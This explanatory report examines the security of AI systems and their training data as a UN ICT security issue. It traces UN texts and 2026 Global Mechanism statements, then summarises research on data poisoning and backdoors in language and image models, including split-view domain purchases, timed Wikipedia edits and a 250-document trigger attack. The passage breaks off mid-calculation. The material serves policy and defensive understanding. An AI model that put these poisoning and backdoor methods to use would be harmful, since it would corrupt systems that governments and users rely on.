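# The security of AI systems and their training data as a matter of state ICT security

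## What is being protected: data, models and the systems built on them

AI security is the protection of machine-learning systems against people who try to corrupt, copy or disable them. It covers the training data (the examples a model learns from), the model itself, and the software, hardware and services around it. Computer scientists who study attacks on such systems call their field adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists work from 2004 on fooling spam filters among the field's early results. Twenty years later, in July 2024, the member states of a United Nations working group on information and communications technologies (ICTs) recorded concern about the safety and security of AI systems and their training data, and in 2025 they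 underscored the need to ensure both.

### From traffic records to a working model

Suppose a foreign ministry wants a model that screens its network traffic and flags connections that look like intrusions. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written by the US National Security Agency with other American agencies and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, covers six stages in the life cycle of such a system: planning, collecting data, building the model, verifying it, deploying it, and monitoring it in use.

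Once the plan is settled, the ministry's engineers export records of past connections, which show who contacted whom, when, for how long and how many bytes they exchanged. Analysts mark each record as benign or malicious. A single ministry sees few serious intrusions, so the team also downloads a collection of attack traffic compiled by someone else. Outsiders can already affect the system at this stage. Whoever maintains the downloaded collection, or breaks into the server that hosts it, can alter the records. Anyone on the internet can also send packets to the ministry's public website, so strangers determine part of what the traffic log contains.

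Then comes training. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Feed in a record x and the formula returns a score f(x; w), say between 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. With random weights the scores are worthless. The training algorithm compares each score with the analysts' label y, computes a penalty ℓ for the gap, and averages the penalties over all n records:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

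Training adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss L, and repeats this many times. L is a sum with one term for each training record. Nothing in the calculation distinguishes a planted record from a legitimate one, so both affect the weights in the same way.

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights. Whoever holds the file can run the model on their own machine or change it. Vassilev and colleagues list what an attacker might control during training: part of the data, the labels, the weights, or the code of the learning algorithm, which often includes open-source libraries from third parties. Many teams adapt a model that another organisation has trained instead of training one from scratch, and so take on whatever went into it. If several ministries train a model jointly through federated learning, each trains on its own logs and sends updates to a common server,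 so one dishonest member can send false updates.

Before release, the team tests the model on records it held back from training and counts the errors. This catches a model that performs badly in general, but it reveals little about how the model handles inputs that nobody thought to include. The test can therefore miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker's chosen trigger is present.

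Once the model is live, it scores every new connection, and the system blocks those above a threshold. An intruder can now get through without access to the ministry's machines by shaping the traffic until its score drops below the threshold. This is called evasion. Network traffic is harder to disguise than a photograph because altered packets still have to work as packets, and Vassilev and colleagues report that methods developed for images yield infeasible traffic when applied directly. Researchers have since designed methods around those constraints and applied them to classifiers of malicious traffic. The security company Palo Alto Networks also reported that, in a demonstration, it evaded a deep-learning detector for the traffic between malware and its controllers. Recent methods that use only a model's answers typically succeed in fewer than a thousand queries, though a guarded network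 presumably allows fewer attempts than a public service does.

Traffic changes, so the ministry retrains the model on its recent logs, perhaps every month. Traffic that outsiders sent to the live system in March becomes training data in April, so an attacker who could only evade the old model can now influence the new one. The NSA and its partners call for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback goes into the model, and for protecting that data to the same standard as the original training set. As early as 2006, researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and others later did the same to detectors of unusual network traffic.

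### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harms by the property that an attacker violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn something. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and availability that the people who need it can use it when they need it. Applied to the ministry's model, the violations look like this:

| | Training data | Weights | Running system |
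|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An outsider reads the logs and learns whom the ministry talks to | An outsider copies the file and studies which traffic it lets through | Repeated queries reveal facts about the training records or the model |
| Integrity | An outsider adds, changes or relabels records | An outsider edits the numbers, or supplies a doctored model | An intruder shapes traffic so that it scores as benign |
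| Availability | An intruder deletes the logs, and the ministry cannot retrain | An intruder deletes or encrypts the file | Costly inputs slow the model down, or false alarms bury the analysts |

Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where the table has confidentiality, as is customary in their field. They add that even if the data and the weights are cryptographically protected throughout training, someone may still extract information about either just by querying the finished model.

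Damage to the integrity of training data also affects the systems built on it, because a changed record alters the model's weights, and the altered weights change its decisions. A ministry can therefore run a corrupted model even if its own servers have not been compromised.

Availability can fail without an outage. If a network carries ten million harmless connections a day and a model wrongly flags one in 100,000, a small team can check the hundred false alarms. If poisoning raises the rate to one in 1,000, the team faces ten thousand, and someone soon switches the model off. Such detectors need very few false alarms and very few misses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that trying to meet these demands together leaves the models susceptible to attack.

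### Behaviour that nobody wrote

The ministry's older firewall follows written rules. If it lets through something it should have stopped, an engineer can find the faulty rule, correct it, and tell an auditor what went wrong. The screening model has no such rule to find, because machine-learning models "learn their decision logic from data", as NSA and its partners put it, and an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. The code that runs the model may be flawless, since it only multiplies and adds. The fault is spread across the model's weights, none of which need be wrong on its own.

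Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software, for which a vendor writes a patch. The team may have to find the bad records (if it can), remove them, retrain the model and repeat all the tests, because the retrained model may misjudge inputs that the old one handled correctly. A hand-written rule in front of the model sometimes works as a stopgap. The agencies describe one remedy that does not require finding the bad records, adding enough clean examples to outnumber them, but it works only during training. If other ministries have already adapted the model for their own networks, their versions may have the same fault.

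Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs like those in cryptography, where researchers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. They add that many defences are in use simply because they appear to work. A cleverer attack can quickly overturn that evidence, as has happened with published defences in the past.

AI systems have many of the same weaknesses as ordinary software. A model runs on servers with passwords, libraries and bugs, and an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials needs to know nothing about machine learning. The NIST taxonomy leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity, but the ministry has to deal with them as well as with attacks specific to machine learning.

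### Safety and security, target and weapon

"AI safety" has broad uses, but when contrasted with "security" it usually refers to harm that arises without an attacker, while security concerns harm that somebody causes on purpose. The ministry's model can go wrong either way. The most common cause that involves no attacker is data drift, in which the traffic the model receives becomes different from the traffic it was trained on. NSA and its partners give examples: a data feed switches from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware appears, or a merger changes who opens which files and the system wrongly flags the new pattern as a threat.

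Drift and sabotage can look alike to an analyst. The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow, gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker. This probably helps against crude attacks, but a switch from miles to kilometres, which the agencies list as a cause of drift, would show up overnight, and a patient attacker can work slowly. A backdoor need not change the accuracy figures until someone uses the trigger. Telling a safety problem from a security problem in a live system may therefore take an investigation, even though the distinction is easy in theory.

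Attacks also differ in the role that AI plays. AI is the target when an outsider poisons the ministry's training data, and the weapon when an outsider uses a language model to write the malware that the ministry's system is meant to catch. The United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2024), the working group's annual report, covers both roles in a single paragraph, along with AI as a help to defenders. The two roles call for different remedies, since protecting the target means guarding data and weights, while limiting the weapon means controlling what a model will do for its users. Evidence about one role also does not apply to the other, so a rise in AI-written malware is not evidence of whether the ministry's training logs are sound. In some attacks, AI is both target and weapon. Researchers who wanted to get past the email protection of the company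 Proofpoint trained their own model to imitate it, studied the copy, and used what they learned against the original.

### What ICT security and a consensus report mean at the United Nations

ICT security is the UN's term for something close to cybersecurity, considered in the context of international security. The working group dealt with threats such as the use of ICTs in conflicts between states, attacks on critical infrastructure and tampering with supply chains. A criminal who fools a bank's fraud detector is ordinarily a matter for the police, unless the consequences are large enough to affect international peace. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the topic to 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on it. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six groups of governmental experts and two open-ended working groups after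 that. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, followed them and held its first substantive session in July 2026.

The second working group, which sat from 2021 to 2025, was open to all member states and decided by consensus, meaning without a vote. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, a chair asks whether there is consensus, and a text is adopted if no delegation formally objects.

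Some states did not object to the final report but did not fully agree with it. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Australia accepted the report but noted that parts of it did not fully match its national positions. The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs because of references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Cuba denied that there was any common understanding on the "neutrality" of technology, which appears in the same paragraph as the sentence on securing AI.

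Objections also shape a text before it is adopted. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compared the first working group's 2021 report with the chair's summary of the debate. It found that disinformation, election interference and the stockpiling of software vulnerabilities took up much more of the discussion than the agreed text suggests. Two of the expert groups, in 2004 and 2017, could not agree on a report. A sentence's inclusion in a consensus report is therefore decent evidence that no government minded it enough to block it, but little evidence of how many governments wanted it.

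Endorsement by the General Assembly does not turn such a report into law either. According to UNODA, the Assembly endorsed the 2025 report in a resolution, but resolutions of this kind are recommendations, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains.

The UN's eleven norms of responsible state behaviour are voluntary in the same sense. In the working group's final report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 2025), states described norms as expectations against which the international community can assess a state's conduct. They added that norms neither replace nor alter international law, which is binding. If a foreign intelligence service poisoned the ministry's training data, the ministry's government could cite a norm in public and in diplomatic notes, but the norm alone would give it no legal claim. Whether the act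 also broke international law would be a separate question. The sentences on the security of AI systems and their training data have weaker standing than the norms, because they appear in the chapters on threats, where states describe their concerns, and prescribe no particular conduct.

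## How the concern entered United Nations texts

When the General Assembly created the working group, it told states to study threats to information security and gave one example, data security. The mandate did not mention AI. Delegations introduced the subject in 2023, over the objections of China and Russia, and in July 2025 all delegations accepted a sentence on the need to secure AI systems and training data. The sentence is short, and most of the evidence for its meaning comes from earlier texts and delegations' spoken statements.

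### Data security without AI

The first proposal that states debated under the heading of "data security" was the Global Initiative on Data Security, which China submitted on 1 December 2021. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, writing for the disarmament institute UNIDIR, the initiative sought among other things to regulate how data crosses borders, and tied that to state sovereignty. This differs from what the term suggests, which is protecting stored records, such as a ministry's training logs, against theft and alteration. Syria and Russia supported the initiative, while the European Union and the United Kingdom criticised its inclusion. States disagreed about the proposal and about whether the group should discuss it at all. The group's first annual report, in 2022, recorded little progress on data security.

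In the same round of talks, delegations mentioned AI mostly as something for the future, but they discussed two issues that bear on it. The first was the supply chain. They cited SolarWinds, a company whose network software attackers had used to reach its customers, and a flaw in Log4j, a logging component inside a great many programs. In both cases a single weak component exposed many users who had never examined it, and a pre-trained model can do the same. The second was the attack surface, the number of points where an attacker can try to get in. The 2022 report said in general terms that "new and emerging technologies" widen it.

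### ChatGPT, biased data and the mandate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 the talks turned to AI. Delegations mostly raised concerns about misuse or malfunction. El Salvador, France and Ireland warned that language models could make ordinary cybercrime worse. Bangladesh, Kenya and Mauritius spoke of misinformation, while Germany, Japan and others spoke of machines that make decisions on their own. Germany and Australia also raised the effects of bias in the data sets used to train language models.

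Bias is a different problem from poisoning. Suppose Kenya buys an intrusion detector trained only on North American traffic. The detector may flag ordinary connections in Nairobi as suspicious because its training data contained nothing like them. That is a safety problem, and it becomes a security problem only if an outsider inserts false records into the data set. The earliest remarks on training data that Persi Paoli and colleagues cite were therefore about safety. That may be why later texts pair "safety and security", although the UNIDIR study does not trace the phrase to anyone.

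Some delegations raised weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Persi Paoli and colleagues group what states said about new technologies into five points: these technologies can create new vulnerabilities, lower the barriers for attackers, increase the speed and scale of attacks, make deception more convincing and, in the case of quantum computers, undermine encryption. The first point includes the security of AI systems, for which the study cites El Salvador and Kenya in 2023 and the United Kingdom in December of that year as examples. The other four concern attackers' use of technology.

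China, Russia and a group of like-minded states, for which Nicaragua spoke, objected that the discussion exceeded the UN group's mandate and intruded on other UN processes. Nicaragua spoke for such a group again in July 2024, this time against bringing cryptocurrency into the discussion, and named twelve members, including China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela.

States on all sides often argued about the mandate. In 2022 the European Union, Australia and the Netherlands pointed out that a separate UN committee was already dealing with cybercrime, and the European Union and Britain resisted China's data initiative. Such objections concern which body should discuss AI, and a state can raise them while accepting that AI systems are open to attack.

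The objection was reasonable for AI questions unrelated to intrusions or networks, such as effects on employment, but it is weaker for poisoned data. The mandate covers "potential threats" and explicitly includes data security, and breaking into a server to alter training records is an ICT attack by any ordinary definition. Persi Paoli and colleagues report no direct reply to the objectors in 2023, but the wording that states adopted a year later looks like a compromise with them.

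### Paragraph 23, July 2024

The group adopted its third annual report, the United Nations' *Report of the open-ended working group* (2024), on 12 July 2024. In paragraph 23, states expressed "particular concern regarding the safety and security of AI systems" and their training data, but only "as used in the context of ICT security". This language was evidently new, because states footnoted what they repeated from earlier reports, and paragraph 23 has no footnotes, unlike the paragraphs on either side.

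The closing words can grammatically be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, states were worried about models that do security work, such as a detector that screens a ministry's traffic, but not about a hospital's diagnostic model. On the broad reading, they meant any AI system, insofar as an attack on it is a matter of ICT security. That would include the hospital's model, at least if the attack were serious enough to concern other states. Both readings keep AI within the group's own subject, as the objectors had demanded. The qualifier may have been needed to win their agreement, but this is a guess.

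In the threat chapter of the 2024 report, states used the phrase "particular concern" for only three matters: the security of AI systems and their training data, ransomware, and interference in the internal affairs of other countries.

The rest of the paragraph turns from AI as a target to its effects on defence and attack. States listed benefits for defenders, such as faster response to incidents, and predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. They wanted a better understanding of the risks of new technologies and stronger security throughout their life cycle. The reference to the life cycle is useful for training data because the life cycle starts long before anyone installs a finished product.

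### Paragraph 26, July 2025

Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that by the last round of talks, delegations had largely stopped treating AI as a threat multiplier and described it as a neutral technology with good and bad uses. South Korea, Italy, Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil were among them. This framing remained acceptable in negotiations because governments could acknowledge the risks without sounding alarmed. In paragraph 26 of the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), adopted on 11 July, states merged two paragraphs from the year before and rewrote the sentence on securing AI.

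| | Paragraph 23 (2024) | Paragraph 26 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| States' attitude | "particular concern" | "the need to ensure" |
| Object | Safety and security of AI systems and of data for training "machine learning and AI models" | Safety and security of AI systems and of data for training "AI models" |
| Limit in the sentence | "as used in the context of ICT security" | None |
| Position | Opens a paragraph of its own on AI | Fourth of six sentences on new technologies |
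| AI in attackers' hands | More attacks, with greater impact | Lower barriers to entry, AI-generated malware, deepfakes |
| AI in defenders' hands | Several benefits, such as faster response | "security solutions", without detail |
| Measures | Better understanding of risks; security throughout the life cycle | None for AI; preparation for quantum-safe encryption |

The change from a concern to a need to ensure something is a modest step up, because it implies a task. States did not write who should do the ensuring, or how, and the chapter's only recommendation is that they continue to discuss threats and possible cooperative measures. AI security also moved from a short list of particular concerns, where ransomware and foreign interference remain, to a longer list of things worth protecting. The new sentence resembles what states wrote about undersea cables, where they highlighted "the need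 to secure" them.

The missing limit matters more, though less than it first appears. States opened the chapter, as they had in 2024, by confining it to ICT threats in the context of international security. Taken alone, the 2025 sentence covers every AI system, even a school's homework assistant, but a government that wants to exclude the assistant can still cite that opening. Nobody can now argue, as they could in 2024, that the sentence covers only models that do security work. It plainly covers a hospital's diagnostic model or a power company's forecasting system.

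States also dropped the passage on the life cycle of new technologies. In its place, in the paragraph on supply chains, they called for security by design "throughout the lifecycle of ICT products and services". An AI system on the market is presumably such a product. It is less clear whether a set of web pages that someone collected to train the system counts as part of that product, and the final text does not clarify this.

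In the next paragraph, on data protection and data security, states named AI among the technologies that accumulate data, alongside cloud computing and connected devices. The 2024 version had named no such technologies. The change finally linked the mandate's one example to AI, but the stated reason was the "growth and aggregation" of data. That suggests a concern about leaks from large data stores, whereas poisoning alters the data itself, and an attacker can poison a data set that is entirely public.

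### No mention of poisoning

Neither threat chapter contains the words "poisoning" or "tampering", or mentions stolen models. States did use other technical terms in both years, listing ransomware, wiper malware, trojans, phishing, man-in-the-middle attacks and distributed denial-of-service attacks. The closest they came to AI was a concern about "harmful hidden functions" in ICT products and the integrity of supply chains. A model with a backdoor would fit that description, but states did not make the connection in either text.

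The most likely explanation is that delegations talk about what has happened to them. In the last round, Ireland recalled the 2021 ransomware attack on its health service, and Albania described a long-running intrusion into its health infrastructure. In their UNIDIR study, Persi Paoli and colleagues list the events that shaped the debate, including ransomware attacks on governments, the SolarWinds breach, the war in Ukraine and the exploding pagers in Lebanon. The list includes AI because of its rapid adoption after ChatGPT, but it includes no attack on an AI system, such as the poisoning of a government's model. Even where the study describes how much more technical the debate became, its AI examples are AI-generated malware and deepfakes.

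That suggests the sentence on securing AI is based more on foresight than on experience. It does not show that poisoning is rare, because the owner of a backdoored model may never find out, whereas a hospital knows within minutes that ransomware has locked its files.

### Who spoke of AI as a target in July 2026

The Global Mechanism's first substantive session ran from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. It gave states their first chance to explain at length what they meant. The threat debate began on the afternoon of 20 July and continued through both meetings the next day. The UN publishes transcripts made by speech-recognition software, including *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), and warns that they are not official records. Several speeches were also interpreted, so the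 exact wording is less certain than the substance.

In the first two meetings of the debate, delegations made more than sixty statements on threats. More than thirty of these treated AI only as something that attackers use, often adding that defenders can use it too. Roughly fifteen, including that of the United States, did not mention AI. Five states spoke of attacks on AI systems or of weaknesses in them:

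- Mexico listed model security, data integrity, the AI supply chain and the ability to respond to incidents, and explicitly separated these from malicious use.
- Colombia wanted states to consider attacks on AI systems themselves and effective measures for protecting them.
- Estonia spoke of "attacks targeting AI systems through manipulation or poisoning", the only use of the word "poisoning" in either meeting.
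- Singapore wanted states to prepare for AI as a threat, work with AI as a tool and "defend AI as a target".
- Switzerland mentioned new vulnerabilities "associated with the AI systems themselves", in one clause of a long statement.

A few other states came close to raising the security of AI systems. Indonesia spoke of "new dependencies and vulnerabilities" and Ukraine of a larger attack surface, but neither said whether AI itself was the weak point. Thailand complained of backdoors planted in ICT supply chains but did not connect them to AI.

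The European Union, the African Group and the Pacific Islands Forum, each speaking for many governments, were among those that discussed only the misuse of AI. Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom did the same in their national statements, although UNIDIR cites all three for raising training data or the vulnerability of AI systems in 2023. According to the United Nations transcript of the second morning, Canada described models that find unknown software flaws and write the code to exploit them, and Germany reported that maintainers of open-source software were under growing strain. Compared with these problems, the poisoning of training data must have seemed remote to most delegations, which would explain their focus on misuse.

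### The reasons states gave, and some they did not

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text gives a specific reason for securing AI systems and their data. In July 2026, states argued that this security matters because important services are coming to depend on AI. Mexico described AI as becoming a layer on which critical infrastructure rests. Estonia made the same argument at greater length, saying that governments, banks and operators of critical infrastructure create new vulnerabilities and attractive targets as they build AI into their services. This argument holds even if models are no easier to attack than other software, because a successful attack would now cause more to fail.

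In its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the digital-rights organisation Access Now gives a different reason for concern, which is that weaknesses in AI tools put their users at risk. It asks for specific recognition that these tools have "glaring security vulnerabilities", with grave consequences for the confidentiality of people's data, the integrity of information and the availability of systems.

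No delegation at those two meetings explicitly made either of two other obvious arguments. The first is that many governments may adapt the same few models, so one corrupted model would reach them all. That would make AI security a collective problem, unlike bad data in a single ministry.

The second is that a government that buys a model from abroad usually cannot inspect how the supplier trained it, so it has to trust the supplier and perhaps the supplier's government. Russia came close to making this argument when it complained that large ICT developers, including AI developers, sell worldwide as neutral companies while working for their home countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies. It separately accused developers of building backdoors into software and hardware for intelligence agencies, but did not allege that anyone had put one in an AI model. China defended each country's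 right to choose its AI products independently, which is a point about sovereignty and markets. France worried about a divide between states that can assess the risks of the most advanced models themselves and states that cannot. A buyer that cannot assess these risks would also be unable to detect tampering, but France raised the divide in connection with the models' offensive abilities.

### Iran's account of an attack on its AI infrastructure

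Iran told the meeting of 21 July that the United States and Israel had carried out military strikes and extensive cyber operations against it over the past year. It counted more than a hundred cyberattacks a day during what it called the "February 2026 aggression". It listed telecommunications facilities, data centres, "artificial intelligence infrastructure" and electronics factories among the targets of "coordinated cyber and kinetic attacks".

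Iran gave no locations or technical evidence in the statement, and did not specify whether bombs or malicious code had damaged the AI facilities. It also did not allege that anyone had altered a model or its training data. The damage it described would be a loss of availability, much like the loss of any other computing centre in a war.

Neither accused state addressed the point about AI. The US delegate thanked his Iranian colleague for "illustrating my point" that the cyber domain is about to change for states that abuse it. Israel answered that its operations had complied with international law, and accused Iran of cyberattacks on hospitals and other civilian infrastructure. Iran rejected both replies. The exchange records one government's allegation and is weak evidence of anything more. Iran seems to have had little interest in AI. It wanted the Global Mechanism to deal first with threats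 that states had named earlier. It listed some of these, such as false-flag operations and monopoly in internet governance, but did not include attacks on AI.

### The mandate dispute three years on

By July 2026 the debate had moved from whether the forum may discuss AI to how much of the subject it should cover. Estonia gave the fullest answer to the old objection. It accepted that the Global Mechanism should not negotiate rules on AI governance, which other processes handle, but held that the forum should address AI's effects on cyber threats wherever they fall within its mandate. It counted the poisoning of AI systems among those effects. Switzerland took a similar position, warned against duplicating the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and saw no need for new norms specific to AI.

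New Zealand was stricter and wanted the forum to concentrate on a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity. Securing training data could fit under that heading, though New Zealand did not mention it. Türkiye went furthest in the other direction. It promised to stay within the mandate but proposed voluntary safeguards for the development of highly capable models and an organised exchange of information about incidents in which AI plays a part. The exchange might also cover attacks on AI, if states agreed to include them.

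China's position had changed most. In 2023 it had argued that AI lay outside the working group's mandate. Now it told the meeting that the Global Mechanism was responsible for discussing the risks, and suggested global standards and a global system for testing large AI models. It said the danger had once been theoretical, but new models with powerful offensive and defensive abilities had made it real. It also attacked the governance of AI by private companies and small groups of countries, so it probably changed its position partly because it wanted the subject discussed in a forum where it has a say. The tests it suggested would focus on what models can do to others. Testers might also look for signs that a model had been tampered with, but China did not suggest this.

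### What the thematic groups are to discuss

Two dedicated thematic groups, which were due to meet for the first time in December 2026, are responsible for the next step. The first deals with policy questions that cut across the Global Mechanism's five areas of work: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. The second deals with capacity-building alone. The groups meet informally. Their facilitators report to the plenary and can send it draft recommendations, which states can accept only by consensus.

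In July delegations proposed topics but had not agreed on any when the chair, Ambassador López of El Salvador, closed the discussion of how to organise the groups. She left the programme to be settled in consultations before December. For the first group, Germany named two subjects that many delegations had already supported: the protection of critical infrastructure, and ransomware attacks on essential services such as hospitals. South Korea named the same two. The European Union and Ireland wanted to discuss the health sector, and the Pacific Islands Forum put critical infrastructure first and AI-related threats second. Italy suggested the link between AI and cybersecurity, and South Africa suggested a list of attacks that AI makes worse. Only Estonia and Singapore expressly asked the first group to discuss AI as a target, and both asked it to discuss the misuse of AI as well.

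For the second group, Brazil proposed starting with a survey of existing training and assistance programmes, and the African Group wanted a voluntary fund and a fellowship scheme. Singapore asked the group to consider what help states need with the topics the first group discusses, which could in principle include protecting AI systems.

States disagreed even about how to choose the topics. China noted that they had never agreed on a precise mandate for the first group. It rejected any procedure in which the chair selects the topics with the most support, since that would turn consensus into a kind of vote. It argued that either all states should agree on the topics or each should be free to raise the issues it considers important. If the chair selects the most popular topics, critical infrastructure and ransomware will probably fill the time, and attacks on AI systems will come up only as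 one of many dangers to infrastructure. Under China's alternative, Estonia could raise data poisoning without other states' support, though the plenary would still need everyone's agreement to adopt a recommendation on it.

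## How poisoned training data changes a model

Estonia warned the Global Mechanism about the "poisoning" of AI systems. In computer science, poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The developer trains the model and may do so without making a mistake.

### One optimisation inside another

Suppose the foreign ministry has n honest traffic records, the set D, and an attacker slips in m records of their own, the set P. The ministry then trains on everything it has:

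w*(P) = the w that minimises (1/(n+m)) · [ Σ over D of ℓ( f(x; w), y ) + Σ over P of ℓ( f(x; w), y ) ]

As before, ℓ is the penalty for the gap between a record's score f(x; w) and its label y. The ministry ends up with the weights w*(P), which depend on what the attacker planted. The attacker rates those weights by a measure of their own, A, and looks for the best records to plant:

choose P, with at most m records, to maximise A( w*(P) )

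This is a bilevel problem. It is very hard to solve exactly, because checking a single candidate P takes a full training run on data the attacker has mostly never seen. Researchers who simulate these attacks usually skip the optimisation. They write the planted examples using a plausible method, train a model and measure what happens, so a cleverer attacker might do better than their results suggest.

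Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the developer's side as a mixture:

L(w) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(w) + ε · L_poison(w)

The symbol ε is the poisoned share of the data, which is m/(n+m) in the ministry's case. The formula makes it natural to think of poison as a percentage, as most researchers did for years.

### Three things an attacker may want

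The choice of A determines the kind of attack. If A is the model's average error on ordinary inputs, the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, which takes a lot of poison. Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared them with clean models of the same size. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly, and found that its rise roughly followed a power law, C·εᵃ. They also prove that if everything varies smoothly with ε, the damage should grow with ε squared, because the clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the model hardly raise it. Under that rule, cutting the poison from 1% of the data to 0.1% cuts the damage a hundredfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so the rule did not hold for real models, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. They still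 had to use larger shares of poison than backdoor studies use.

An attacker with a small budget does better to target certain inputs, such as connections to the attacker's own server, and may only need the model to give the wrong answer on those. With a language model, the target may be a topic, such as every question that compares two brands of printer.

For a backdoor, A has two parts: how reliably the trigger produces the planted behaviour, and how normally the model behaves without the trigger, since normal behaviour lets the model pass the developer's tests. A supplier can also plant a backdoor directly in the weights, but an outsider has to plant it through the training data.

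### A poisoned set with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, every planted example has the label that an honest expert would give it, so checking the labels does not reveal the poison.

A simplified version of the ministry's detector shows how this can work. Let the score be σ(s + v·t), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious). The number s summarizes a connection's ordinary features. The number t is 1 if the connection carries a certain marker, such as a permitted but very unusual value in a packet header, and 0 otherwise. The weight on that marker, v, starts at 0, and training on honest records doesn't change it because none of them carries the marker.

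The attacker now sends harmless connections that carry the marker. Analysts inspect them and correctly label them benign. With the standard penalty, each connection lowers v by η·p, where η is the size of a training step and p is the score the model currently gives the connection. Harmless traffic that looks suspicious, such as a bulk transfer at three in the morning, works better for the attacker because its higher p lowers v further.

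With η = 0.1, v has to fall to about −3 to bring an intrusion's score down from 0.95 to 0.5. If the planted connections score 0.9 at first, around 50 of them are enough. If they look innocent from the start, at 0.05, the attacker needs about 3,700. These numbers don't depend on how many honest records there are. In a real network each weight affects the response to many different inputs, so honest records would disturb the backdoor somewhat, but the toy model suggests why the percentage of poisoned records may be the wrong measure.

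### Getting examples into someone else's data

Researchers long assumed that attackers could plant training data, without showing how. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do it.

The cheaper attack exploits data sets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists addresses and captions for some 400 million images, which users must download themselves. Some of the domains on the list have expired since its compilers visited them. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users get a different picture from the one the compilers saw. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, or the same share of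 the similar COYO-700M.

Researchers bought a few domains that had hosted images listed in each of ten data sets, served error messages instead of pictures, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They tested the effects of such an attack on their own machines. Because the buyer of a domain can change the images but not the captions, they picked captions that already named the class they wanted and swapped the images. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to get a picture flagged as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

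Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on its official snapshots, which in 2022 came out twice a month. The software that made them copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor reverted it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues compared the predicted times with how fast editors revert vandalism, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For other languages the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%. They concede that blocks and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

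This was the situation in 2022 and 2023. The maintainers of six image data sets have since published cryptographic fingerprints of their images, so anyone who checks them can detect a swapped image. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the data sets for signs that somebody had already used this attack and found none. The one suspicious domain they found belonged to a domain speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

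The effect of the Wikipedia figure on a language model depends on how much of the model's training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the open model OLMo, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would control up to 0.27% of the total. The paper uses this to defend its assumption that an attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia's share has since shrunk as data sets have drawn more on web crawls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents in the newer open data set Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. If an attack's success depended on the percentage of the data the attacker controlled, larger data sets would be steadily safer.

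### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that belief. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text.

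The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then gibberish made of several hundred random tokens. They trained three models for every combination of settings, 72 in all. They then gave each model 300 ordinary openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text it produced. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

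The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, while the models wrote normally without it. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so its poisoned share was:

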